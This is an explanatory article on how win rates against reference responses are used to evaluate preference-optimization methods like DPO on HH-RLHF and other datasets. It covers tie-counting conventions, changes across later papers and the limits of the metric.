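# Win rates against reference responses as a test of preference-optimization methods

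## What does a win rate against reference responses measure?

A win rate is the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. In language-model research, the judge is often a language model. Researchers use win rates to test preference-optimization methods, which train a model on pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked one as better. The trained model answers a few hundred prompts, and the judge compares each answer with a fixed reference response to the same prompt. Many papers take their reference responses from the dataset that supplied the training pairs, commonly HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between assistant replies that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022.

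### Training on preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label. The label marks the response the annotator judged better as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". HH-RLHF contains about 170,000 dialogues. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), each ends with two responses from a large but unidentified language model. The human annotators therefore chose between the responses but did not write them.

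Before they use such pairs, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate given responses. Learning from a comparison needs something more, namely an assumption about how the labels come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score *r* and makes the probability that response 1 beats response 2 depend only on the difference of the scores:

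$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. The formula assigns no probability to ties.

The older way of training on preferences fits a separate reward model to estimate these scores and then uses reinforcement learning to raise them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the reward model. The score of a response is, in effect, how much more probable the model in training makes it than the model from which training began, and training adjusts the model until those scores fit the labels. For a response *y* the score is

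$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and the loss, averaged over the training pairs, is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the chosen and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected response, π<sub>θ</sub> and π<sub>ref</sub> give the probability of a response to the prompt under the model in training and under the starting model, and β is a constant, 0.1 by default, that governs how closely the trained model stays to the starting one. At the first step the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training then makes the chosen response 148 times as probable as it was and the rejected one 148 times less probable (a small shift per word in a long answer). The expression inside σ rises to 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

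A falling loss shows only that the model distinguishes more sharply between two stored texts. To find out what the model writes for a new prompt, someone has to generate responses and have them judged.

The word "reference" has two unrelated uses here. The reference policy is the model π<sub>ref</sub> in the loss, used during training, while a reference response is a piece of text used only in the test. On HH-RLHF, however, both depend on the dataset's chosen responses. Rafailov and colleagues had no ready SFT model for that dataset, so they made their reference policy by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the chosen responses alone. They then tested the finished model against chosen responses from the test split. A win rate above 50% therefore means that the judge prefers the model's answers to the kind of text the model first learned to imitate.

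### The test, step by step

The researcher takes prompts that were not used in training and has the trained model generate one response to each. The responses depend on the sampling temperature, which sets how random generation is (at zero the model always takes the most probable next word), so one model can have several win rates. A script then pairs each response with the stored chosen response, puts the two in random order, and sends them to the judge along with the prompt. In their dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to compare the two responses in one sentence and then answer "A" or "B" for the more helpful one. The script matches the letter to its response and records a win or a loss.

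Two of their published examples show what the win rate counts. One prompt asked for the home address of J.B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune. The chosen response gave some facts about the family and its ranch in Colorado, while the DPO model refused on privacy grounds. GPT-4 preferred the refusal, so the DPO model won. Another prompt was "what is 7 plus 2". The DPO model correctly answered nine but then rambled about an "arithmetic-prefix method". The chosen response was "11", which GPT-4 called direct and accurate, so the DPO model lost. Both examples count equally in the win rate, which doesn't record how close each verdict was or whether it was correct.

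The judging criteria vary from paper to paper. *MallowsPO* (2024) uses a standard prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and allows ties. In *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), the judge, GPT-4o, scores each response on criteria such as correctness, clarity and conciseness, and the response with the higher total wins. An appendix to *MallowsPO* also reports win rates from a reward model, which scores each response without written instructions.

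Papers also differ in how they order the responses. GPT-4 tends to favour whichever answer comes first, so *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) swaps positions at random, which should cancel out the tendency over many prompts. *MallowsPO* has every pair judged in both orders and counts a response as the winner if it wins both times, or wins once and ties once.

With *W* wins, *T* ties and *L* losses on *N* prompts, the usual formula counts a tie as half a win:

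$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}$$

Suppose a model's responses to ten prompts win five comparisons, tie two and lose three. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is (5 + 1)/10 = 60%. *MallowsPO* gives the formula in this form, and *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) applies the same rule by awarding one point for a win, half a point for a tie and none for a loss. Under this rule, 50% means that wins and losses are equal, however many ties there are. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), human annotators had to select one of two responses, so ties could not occur, and 50% likewise means that they liked both systems equally.

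A win rate estimates the probability that a particular judge, given particular instructions, will prefer a newly sampled response from the model to the reference response on a new prompt from the same source, counting a tie as half a win. Changing the judge, the instructions, the temperature, the prompts or the references changes which probability the win rate estimates.

### One name, several quantities

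Not all papers use the formula above. Some divide wins by all comparisons, so a tie counts the same as a loss. Others drop ties and divide wins by the remaining comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues did this in their study with human raters, where the choice hardly mattered because only about 1% of judgments were ties. The win-score divides the difference between wins and losses by the total, then adds one. For 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses, these three methods give 50%, 62.5% and 1.2, respectively.

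| Measure | Calculation | Result | Value at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over all comparisons | 50/100 | 50% | 40% with 20 ties |
| Wins over non-ties | 50/80 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Ties as half a win | (50 + 10)/100 | 60% | 50% |
| Win-score | 1 + (50 − 30)/100 | 1.20 | 1 |

A paper can therefore report the same hundred verdicts as a draw or as a clear lead. The first row is the easiest to misread, because readers may assume that parity is 50% when it falls as ties become more frequent. The win-score is exactly twice the win rate in the third row, which counts ties as half, so it adds no information.

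*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) reports both a win rate and a win-score, so the share of ties can be calculated. On HH-RLHF, a method called KTO won more often than it lost against the model from which training began, even though its win rate was only 35.75%. Combined with that win rate, its win-score of 1.096 implies that it lost about 26% of the comparisons and tied the remaining 38%.

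The choice of measure can also change which method ranks higher. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) trained several variants of DPO on HH-RLHF after flipping 40% of the labels at random, and compared each with standard DPO on 800 prompts. An earlier variant, rDPO, has a higher win rate than their own method, PACMR-DPO (41.38% against 40.63%), but a lower win-score (1.2213 against 1.2400). The published figures imply 331 wins, 315 ties and 154 losses for rDPO, and 325 wins, 342 ties and 133 losses for PACMR-DPO. PACMR-DPO therefore won six fewer comparisons than rDPO but also lost 21 fewer. If ties count as half a win, both methods beat standard DPO, rDPO with 61% and PACMR-DPO with 62%.

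The judge, GPT-5.1, had to answer A or B and could not declare a tie. Qu and colleagues had it judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed or when one was invalid. Around 40% of the comparisons ended in ties, which show that the judge failed to settle them but don't establish that the responses were equally good.

*Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) uses "win rate" for a different measure. In describing a check of its DPO code on HH-RLHF, the paper defines the win rate as the percentage of test prompts on which the model correctly distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. Taken literally, this requires only the DPO scores of two stored responses, with no judge or newly generated text, so a model could do well on it and still write poor answers. But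 the definition may be loosely worded, because the paper plots this win rate against sampling temperature, which doesn't affect how a model scores existing text.

### What the model is compared with

A win rate of 60% means little unless the reader knows where the reference responses came from. On HH-RLHF they are usually the chosen responses, so the win rate measures how often the trained model beats the better of two responses from an older model. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, Rafailov and colleagues compared the model's summaries with the human-written ones.

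*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* instead uses the SFT model's answers to the test prompts as the references. The win rate then measures how much preference optimization improves on the SFT model, and 50% means the extra training made no difference the judge could detect. Here the SFT model is both the reference policy and the source of the reference responses, which is one reason readers confuse the two.

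The reference responses can also come from a fixed outside model. One evaluation in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* uses a November 2023 version of GPT-4 both to write the reference responses and to judge the comparisons. A small model may score far below 50% against such a strong opponent even if training has improved it a great deal.

Qu and colleagues used the outputs of a rival method, standard DPO, as the baseline for their win rates. This compares each method directly with DPO, but rDPO and PACMR-DPO were never compared with each other. Their ranking depends on how each did against DPO's responses. Any table that ranks methods by their win rates against chosen responses also compares those methods only indirectly.

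Under the Bradley-Terry model, if method A has a higher win rate than method B against the same reference response on a single prompt, then A is better on that prompt, because the chance of beating a fixed opponent always rises with the score. This may not hold when win rates are averaged over prompts. Suppose the reference response scores zero on each of two prompts. Method A scores 5 on the first and −0.5 on the second, while method B scores 1 on both. B has the higher average win rate against the reference, at 73% to A's 69%. But in a direct comparison, A beats B 98% of the time on the first prompt and 18% on the second, or 58% overall.

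## How did this become the usual test?

The win-rate test spread from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. In one small experiment, on the sentiment of film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues could treat a classifier's score as the true quality of an output. They had no such measure for summaries and chat responses, so they measured win rates instead, using GPT-4 in place of human raters. They ran the test on Reddit posts from TL;DR, dialogue from HH-RLHF and, more briefly, news articles. Later researchers reused the datasets, the small starting models and much of the wording of the judge's instructions, but they changed parts of the procedure, so their results are less comparable than they look.

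### Summaries of Reddit posts

In the TL;DR experiment, Rafailov and colleagues compared several ways of training GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. Their starting point was an SFT model, a copy of GPT-J that an outside group had fine-tuned on human-written summaries of forum posts. They trained one version with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for raising a reward model's scores. A further version received only more supervised fine-tuning, on the chosen summaries. All the versions share a starting point, so differences between their win rates come from the training and its settings. The preference labels came from an earlier project, whose annotators had compared summaries by a different but similarly trained model.

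The models then summarized posts from the test split at temperatures between 0 and 1, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the human-written one. At temperature 0, DPO reached a win rate of about 61% and PPO reached 57%, its best result. At high temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses to each prompt and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Further fine-tuning the SFT model on the chosen summaries hardly improved its win rate.

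Rafailov and colleagues point out that they barely tuned β, so these figures may underestimate DPO. They give no margin of error for either win rate, so readers can't tell from the percentages alone whether the four-point lead is more than chance.

GPT-4, the judge, was given one of two versions of the instructions for the summarization task. The plain version asks which summary better covers the most important points of the post. The longer one adds "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and states that a good summary is precise and concise. The main results use the longer version because, with the plain one, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than human raters did.

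### Dialogue, with chosen responses as the reference

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, and compared its responses with those marked as preferred in the HH-RLHF test split. They used only conversations in which a person asks one question and the assistant replies once. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) judged each pair of responses, shown in random order.

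The prompt opens with the question "For the following query to a chatbot, which response is more helpful?" It doesn't define "helpful" or mention harm, even though HH-RLHF also covers harmlessness. A model that rightly refuses a dangerous request wins only if GPT-4 picks the refusal as more helpful.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with three alternatives: the base Pythia model with two worked examples in its prompt, the model fine-tuned on chosen responses, and best-of-128 sampling from that fine-tuned model. They tried each method at several temperatures and reported the comparison at each method's best one. If they chose those temperatures using the same test prompts, every method's score is slightly inflated, especially where scores vary a lot with temperature.

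The paper shows the dialogue results as curves in a figure and gives no percentages in the text. The text describes DPO as the only "computationally efficient" method to improve on the chosen responses, with results similar to or better than those of best-of-128 sampling. The figure's caption omits the qualifier and calls DPO the only method that improves on them. The qualifier matters because it excludes best-of-128 sampling, which needs no further training of the model that writes the responses but would make a user wait for 128 responses to every query.

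Rafailov and colleagues never state how many dialogue prompts they used, and they give no intervals for the win rates in their text or tables. Readers therefore can't work out the margin of error for the dialogue experiment, which is the one later papers copied most directly.

### Stand-ins for missing models

Unlike the summarization experiment, the dialogue experiment had no ready SFT model, so its reference policy was Pythia fine-tuned on the chosen responses. DPO ideally starts from pairs of responses that the reference policy wrote and people then labelled, but a different model wrote the pairs in HH-RLHF. Fine-tuning reduces this mismatch but can't remove it, because the model is trained only on the responses that annotators preferred.

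The other missing model was a working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a six-billion-parameter model (going by its name) that others had trained with PPO on HH-RLHF. They found no prompt or temperature that made it outperform the smaller base model, Pythia-2.8B. This was most likely due to a fault in the downloaded model or in how it was prompted, so the result is weak evidence about PPO in general.

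They therefore used best-of-128 sampling, which they called a rough proxy for PPO. Both methods favour responses that score highly on the same kind of reward model, but best-of-N avoids the instability of reinforcement learning. It can also be a very strong baseline. If the reward model and the judge agreed perfectly, the best of 128 responses would beat one fresh response from the same model 128 times out of 129. In practice, the gains levelled off between about 64 and 128 samples.

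Best-of-128 sampling can only pick from what the fine-tuned model already writes, while PPO changes the model and could in principle move it further. Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 as a proxy for PPO partly because of their TL;DR results, and they had no working PPO model on HH-RLHF to check it against. Their direct evidence that DPO matches or beats reinforcement learning on real preference data comes from summarization. The dialogue experiment supports that claim only to the extent that best-of-128 performs like PPO on dialogue.

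### News articles

In a third test, Rafailov and colleagues had the DPO and PPO models from the TL;DR experiment summarize articles from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news stories with summaries. The models had trained on Reddit posts, so this tested how well they handled unfamiliar text. The judge received the longer summarization prompt, with "forum post" replaced by "news article".

| Method | Win rate at temperature 0 | Win rate at temperature 0.25 |
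|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| PPO | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The temperatures were chosen because they had worked best on TL;DR, so the news results didn't influence the choice. DPO leads PPO by eight to ten points, about twice its lead on Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that DPO generalizes about as well as PPO, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit prompts.

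On news articles, both methods lose to the dataset's own summaries most of the time. DPO's win rate drops from 61% on Reddit to 36% on news, but this doesn't measure how much worse its summaries became, because the reference summaries changed along with the articles. The comparison between DPO and PPO is easier to interpret because both were judged against the same references.

### What later papers copied and what they changed

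Within a year, researchers were using the same set-up to test variants of DPO. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, adjust β for each batch of training pairs according to how strongly the model already separates the chosen from the rejected responses. They describe their training set-up as "the established protocol in DPO" and take the win-rate test from the DPO paper. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, introduce SamPO, which computes the DPO scores from the same number of words or word pieces in each response, so that a difference in length can't inflate the score. They present HH-RLHF and TL;DR as the datasets of the original DPO paper.

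The evaluation of PACMR-DPO, Qu and colleagues' 2026 method for noisy labels, shows how much the test had changed after three years. The table compares the HH-RLHF tests in these papers.

| Paper | Trained model | Reference response | Judge | Test prompts | Temperature | Seeds and intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia-2.8B | Chosen response | gpt-4-0314 | Not stated | Several, best one compared | No intervals in text or tables |
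| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | Pythia, 410M to 2.8B | Chosen response | GPT-4, version not stated | Not stated | 0 to 1 | No intervals in tables |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | Pythia-2.8B | SFT model's response | gpt-4-turbo | 256 | 0 | One seed, no intervals |
| Qu and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-2-7B | Standard DPO's response | GPT-5.1 | 800 | 0 | One seed, no intervals |

The four papers show that "following DPO" can mean quite different things, but they are too few to show how common each version of the test is. Wu and colleagues copied the test most closely and reprinted the dialogue prompt word for word. Lu and colleagues write that they followed DPO in testing on 256 random samples, although the DPO paper gives no such number. They also replaced the chosen responses with the SFT model's outputs, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* did.

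Qu and colleagues rewrote the question to ask the judge for the more "helpful and harmless" response, and added instructions to prefer relevant, accurate and clear responses. They kept the 2023 request for a one-sentence comparison followed by "A" or "B" almost unchanged. Their judge was a much newer model, but the model they trained, Llama-2-7B, was from 2023.

The purpose of the test also changed. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to know whether DPO could replace reinforcement learning, so the main competitor was PPO or its proxy. None of the three later papers includes PPO in its HH-RLHF comparison. DPO had become the main competitor, and the test now compared variants of one method.

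Reporting improved only partly. Lu and colleagues and Qu and colleagues state the number of prompts, the exact judge and the seed, but a single seed doesn't show how much a result would vary if someone repeated the training. Wu and colleagues state in the NeurIPS conference's author checklist that their results come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, but their tables of win rates contain none of these.

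Even when a paper states its number of prompts, it may calculate the win rate from a different number. Lu and colleagues report a win rate of 74.49% for DPO on HH-RLHF. With 256 comparisons, 190 wins would give 74.22% and 191 would give 74.61%, and counting a tie as half a win doesn't produce 74.49% either. The figure must come from some other count, perhaps one that excludes ties or unusable verdicts.

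### Similar labels, different results

These changes greatly affect the numbers. Wu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both trained Pythia-2.8B with standard DPO on HH-RLHF. Wu and colleagues reported a win rate of 51.51% against the dataset's chosen responses, while Lu and colleagues reported 74.49% against the model's own SFT version. The judge and the value of β also differed, so the reference may not explain the whole 23-point gap. But a reader who compares the two figures directly would wrongly conclude that one team had trained a far better model.

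The original experiment and Lu and colleagues report nearly identical DPO win rates on TL;DR, but this is a coincidence rather than a replication, because they used different baselines and models. In the original experiment, which used GPT-J, GPT-4 preferred the DPO summary to a human-written one 61% of the time. Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and found that GPT-4 preferred the DPO summary to one from the SFT model 60.98% of the time.

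Even a close copy of an earlier test can differ from it in small ways that are easy to miss. For summaries, Wu and colleagues reprint the plain version of the judge's instructions, which Rafailov and colleagues chose not to use for their main results. In a passage on summarization, Wu and colleagues also report that standard DPO's win rate fell to 25% as the temperature rose to 1, while β-DPO's stayed at 54%. In the original experiment, one of DPO's advantages over PPO was that it held up better at high temperatures.

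One possible cause is β. Rafailov and colleagues raised it to 0.5 for summaries, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Wu and colleagues list a default of 0.1 and mention no exception for summaries. If they used 0.1 for summaries too, part of β-DPO's advantage at high temperatures may come from a weaker baseline.

A gain can also look larger when authors report it as a percentage of the starting win rate. Wu and colleagues claim improvements of more than 10% on all three sizes of Pythia. For the largest model, the win rate rose from 51.51% to 57.07%, an increase of 5.56 percentage points, or 10.79% of the starting value.

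### What moved to AlpacaEval

For larger models, researchers turned to a shared benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. It has 805 questions, each with a reference response from GPT-4, and uses GPT-4 as the judge. The result is still a win rate against reference responses, but everyone uses the same questions and references. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses.

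Wu and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 for models with seven and eight billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues used it for models with eight and thirteen billion. Lu and colleagues trained these larger models on UltraFeedback, a newer preference dataset, and also tested them on five benchmarks with fixed answers, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). Neither paper uses Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a language model judges responses against a fixed baseline. Qu and colleagues used only the older TL;DR and HH-RLHF datasets.

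The two scores on AlpacaEval 2 can move in opposite directions. When Wu and colleagues replaced standard DPO with β-DPO on a Mistral-family model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 20.98% to 23.56%, but the ordinary win rate fell from 21.60% to 20.42%. Reporting only one score could therefore make β-DPO look either better or worse than standard DPO.

Papers that use the same benchmark can still train their models differently. Both teams applied standard DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but Wu and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 40.44% and Lu and colleagues reported 23.20%. Differences in training data probably explain much of this gap. Wu and colleagues followed the settings of SimPO, another variant of DPO. Lu and colleagues note that SimPO's developers trained their public model on an augmented version of UltraFeedback, whereas they used the original. In Lu and colleagues'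 evaluation, the public SimPO model scored 43.42% and the version they trained scored 31.29%.

### Why HH-RLHF stayed in use

Authors say they use HH-RLHF for consistency with the DPO paper. A new method needs a baseline that reviewers recognize, and by 2024 DPO on HH-RLHF was a familiar one. Consistency is a strong reason when authors retrain the baseline themselves and judge every method the same way, as all three later papers did, but it gives little support for comparing figures across papers.

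Convenience probably matters too. HH-RLHF supplies text for supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs, test prompts and reference responses in a single download, so researchers can start from a base model and don't need human writers or raters.

The small models used with it also take little compute to train. For 50,000 training examples, Lu and colleagues report four hours on one GPU for Pythia-2.8B, eight hours on eight GPUs for the eight-billion-parameter model and sixteen hours on eight GPUs for the largest. That comes to 4, 64 and 128 GPU-hours. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on four consumer graphics cards by updating only a small set of added parameters.

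The test is inexpensive, so authors can run many variations. Wu and colleagues used HH-RLHF win rates to try nine values of one β-DPO setting and five of another. They also compared six fixed values of a threshold with one that adapts during training. Win rates for these seven options ranged from 53.19% to 57.07%, and they kept the adaptive threshold, which scored highest. They used the same test to choose the method's settings and to show its advantage over DPO.

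Small models also need to be compared with reference responses they can sometimes beat. On AlpacaEval 2, Lu and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter SFT model won only 5.09% of comparisons with GPT-4's responses. A much smaller base model such as Pythia-2.8B would probably win even fewer, which would make it hard to tell training methods apart. Against the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B wins about half the time, so its score can clearly rise or fall.

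## Why use a win rate at all?

With a shared set of reference responses, evaluating 20 models takes 20 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair directly. There is also a theoretical argument for win rates. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that any measure of a model that relies only on preference data and meets two reasonable conditions must be a win rate or a transformed version of one. This is the strongest case for the metric, but it doesn't guarantee that win rates against the same references will rank two methods correctly.

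### Two conditions and what follows from them

Zhang and Ranganath start with how preference data is generated. A researcher chooses a source of prompts and two sources of responses, which may be the same model. Each source gives one response to each prompt, and a label records which response the judge preferred. The researcher controls the prompts and sources, but the labels depend on the judge's preferences. A test of a trained model has the same structure, with the model as one source of responses and a fixed opponent, called the anchor, as the other. In the usual HH-RLHF test, the anchor is the dataset's chosen responses.

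The first condition, preference-consistency, concerns the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the model and the anchor each have a single fixed response to it. The measure must rise whenever the model's response becomes more likely to beat the anchor's. Without this condition, a model that wrote only bad responses could score well.

Prevalence-consistency, the other condition, requires every comparison to count in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose that 80% of the time a model answers a prompt with a response that beats the anchor 90% of the time, and otherwise it gives one that wins 30% of the time. Its score must be the average of the two responses' scores, weighted 80 to 20. If the score is simply the win probability, that gives 78%. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of anchor responses.

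Proposition 3.3 in the paper establishes that the measures meeting both conditions are exactly those of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)\,\big]$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* the model's response, *y*<sub>0</sub> the anchor's response and *h* any strictly increasing function. The proof builds on the simplest case, in which preference-consistency makes the score *h* of the win probability. Any test is a weighted mixture of such cases, and prevalence-consistency makes its score the same weighted mixture of theirs.

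If *h* leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate, which researchers estimate by counting verdicts. Other choices of *h* give some improvements more weight than others. With log-odds, for instance, moving from 98% to 99% counts far more than moving from 50% to 51%.

Zhang and Ranganath's labels do not include a value for ties, but their reasoning also supports counting a tie as half a win rather than dropping it. For example, one set of 100 prompts might give 10 wins and 90 ties, and another set of 100 might give 40 wins and 60 losses. Dropping ties gives the two sets scores of 100% and 40%, which average 70%, but the pooled score is 45%. Counting each tie as half a win gives them scores of 55% and 40%, and both the average and the pooled score are 47.5%.

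### Why accuracy on stored pairs isn't enough

Ranking accuracy is easier to measure than a win rate because it needs no new text and no judge. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of stored pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This measure fails prevalence-consistency because the dataset determines which responses count. Training could raise ranking accuracy by improving the ranking of two stored responses, yet lower the win rate by making the model more likely to write a third, worse response that isn't in the data.

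Most of the preference-trained models that Chen and colleagues tested had ranking accuracies below 60% on common datasets. DPO does little to correct wrong rankings. Chen and colleagues used it to train Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, and when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly.

The DPO loss allows this. In the earlier example, the loss more than halved as training shifted the odds between two responses by a factor of about 22,000. If the starting model had favoured the rejected response by more than that factor, the trained model would still rank the pair wrongly. Such a ratio is quite possible for long texts, since a difference of about 10% per word compounds to 22,000 over 100 words.

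Chen and colleagues also tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO training, using 500 responses to training prompts and a GPT-4 judge from AlpacaEval. Early on, the two rose together. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. These experiments used a single preference dataset, so the turning point may come earlier or later on other datasets.

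A related measure is how often the DPO score, rather than the raw probability, is higher for the chosen response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared this accuracy with win rates on TL;DR, using three sizes of Pythia and seven values of β. It found little or no correlation for DPO or a related method, SLiC. A third method, IPO, showed a weak positive correlation, but this came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures.

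Both experiments show that accuracy on stored pairs can't replace the win rate. Because they use the win rate as the standard, they can't show that it is the better measure.

### When average reward works

Average reward, the mean score a reward model gives a model's responses, comes closer to meeting the conditions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of winning equal the difference between the two responses' scores. Average reward is therefore a win rate with *h* set to log-odds, apart from a constant that depends on the anchor.

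Even so, it can rank methods differently from the ordinary win rate. In the earlier two-prompt example, method A has the higher average score, 2.25 versus 1, but method B has the higher win rate against the reference. Both measures satisfy Proposition 3.3, which gives no reason to choose one *h* over another.

If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, average reward loses this justification. The model requires more than a consistent order. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time. When real preferences break such rules, no set of scores can reproduce them exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that the best-fitting scores then depend on which responses the reward model saw in training. An ordinary win rate doesn't need these scores because it averages comparison outcomes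 directly.

### What the proof leaves open

The proposition concerns the true preferences of whoever the model is meant to please. Papers that test on HH-RLHF use a language model as a substitute for those people, and how well it matches them is an empirical question. In their own experiments, Zhang and Ranganath avoided the problem by training a judge model and using it both to relabel the preference data and to run the final test.

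The proof also takes the prompts and the anchor as given, so it doesn't settle which reference responses to use. Another result in the paper shows how much that choice can matter. Suppose both responses in each training pair come from one model, and a second model learns to reproduce the distribution of chosen responses perfectly. The second model would score 50% against the chosen responses, but it could score up to 67% against fresh responses from the first model, depending on how much those responses vary in quality.

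Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a language model that always writes the highest-scoring response has the highest win rate against every anchor. The same holds under any rule where the chance of winning rises with the difference in scores. Without some such assumption, the best model may change with the anchor. Even under Bradley-Terry, the result covers only a model that is optimal on every prompt. It doesn't help to rank two imperfect models, which papers on new methods usually need to do.

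Finally, the proposition covers only measures that rely on preference data. A mathematics test with known answers uses other information, so the proof gives no reason to prefer a win rate over such a test.

### Two win rates and a third party

Suppose a judge ranks three responses to each of 100 prompts, one from method A, one from method B and the reference. There are no ties, and the judge is perfectly consistent.

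| Prompts | Order, best first | A against reference | B against reference | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | B, A, reference | A wins | B wins | B wins |
| 5 | A, reference, B | A wins | Reference wins | A wins |
| 40 | Reference, B, A | Reference wins | Reference wins | B wins |
| **Total** | | **A wins 60** | **B wins 55** | **B wins 95** |

A paper that reported only win rates against the reference would rank A above B, 60% to 55%. Yet when the judge compares the two methods directly, it prefers B on 95 of the 100 prompts. On those 95 prompts, both methods beat the reference or both lose to it, so A's lead in win rate comes entirely from the other five.

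The example is extreme, but win rates of 60% and 55% don't rule it out. With those win rates, A could beat B on as few as 5 of the 100 prompts or on all of them. In general, if the judge is consistent and there are no ties, a five-point lead guarantees only that A beats B on at least 5% of prompts. Only a lead of more than 50 points guarantees that A wins most direct comparisons.

Such a pattern could arise if B improved most answers slightly but occasionally produced a bad one. A head-to-head win rate doesn't record margins either, so a developer might reasonably choose A if those five failures were serious. But showing that one method produces better responses than another on most prompts requires comparing them directly.

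### Cycles in preferences

In the example, the judge's preferences were transitive on every prompt, meaning that if it preferred X to Y and Y to Z, it also preferred X to Z. Using a single anchor to rank systems relies on this assumption, but Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) note in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that earlier work found it does not hold. If a judge prefers A to the reference, the reference to B, and B to A, comparing A and B through the reference gives the wrong winner even on a single prompt.

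A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. The paper also shows that, with at least three raters, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. That result assumes that rankings are random or depart from randomness in limited ways, whereas real raters often agree that one response is better.

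Language-model judges produce cycles too. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took three models at a time and had a judge compare every pair of their answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, in both orders. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested four judges on 30 news articles with eight summaries each. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates for long answers to questions.

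| Source | Judge | Share of non-transitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar, coherence of summaries | Four judges | 0.8–4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. The rates for long answers are probably somewhat inflated, because *LFQA-HP-1M* treats some triples that can't form a cycle as untestable. Rates also differ depending on which quality is being judged, according to *Who can we trust?* (2026).

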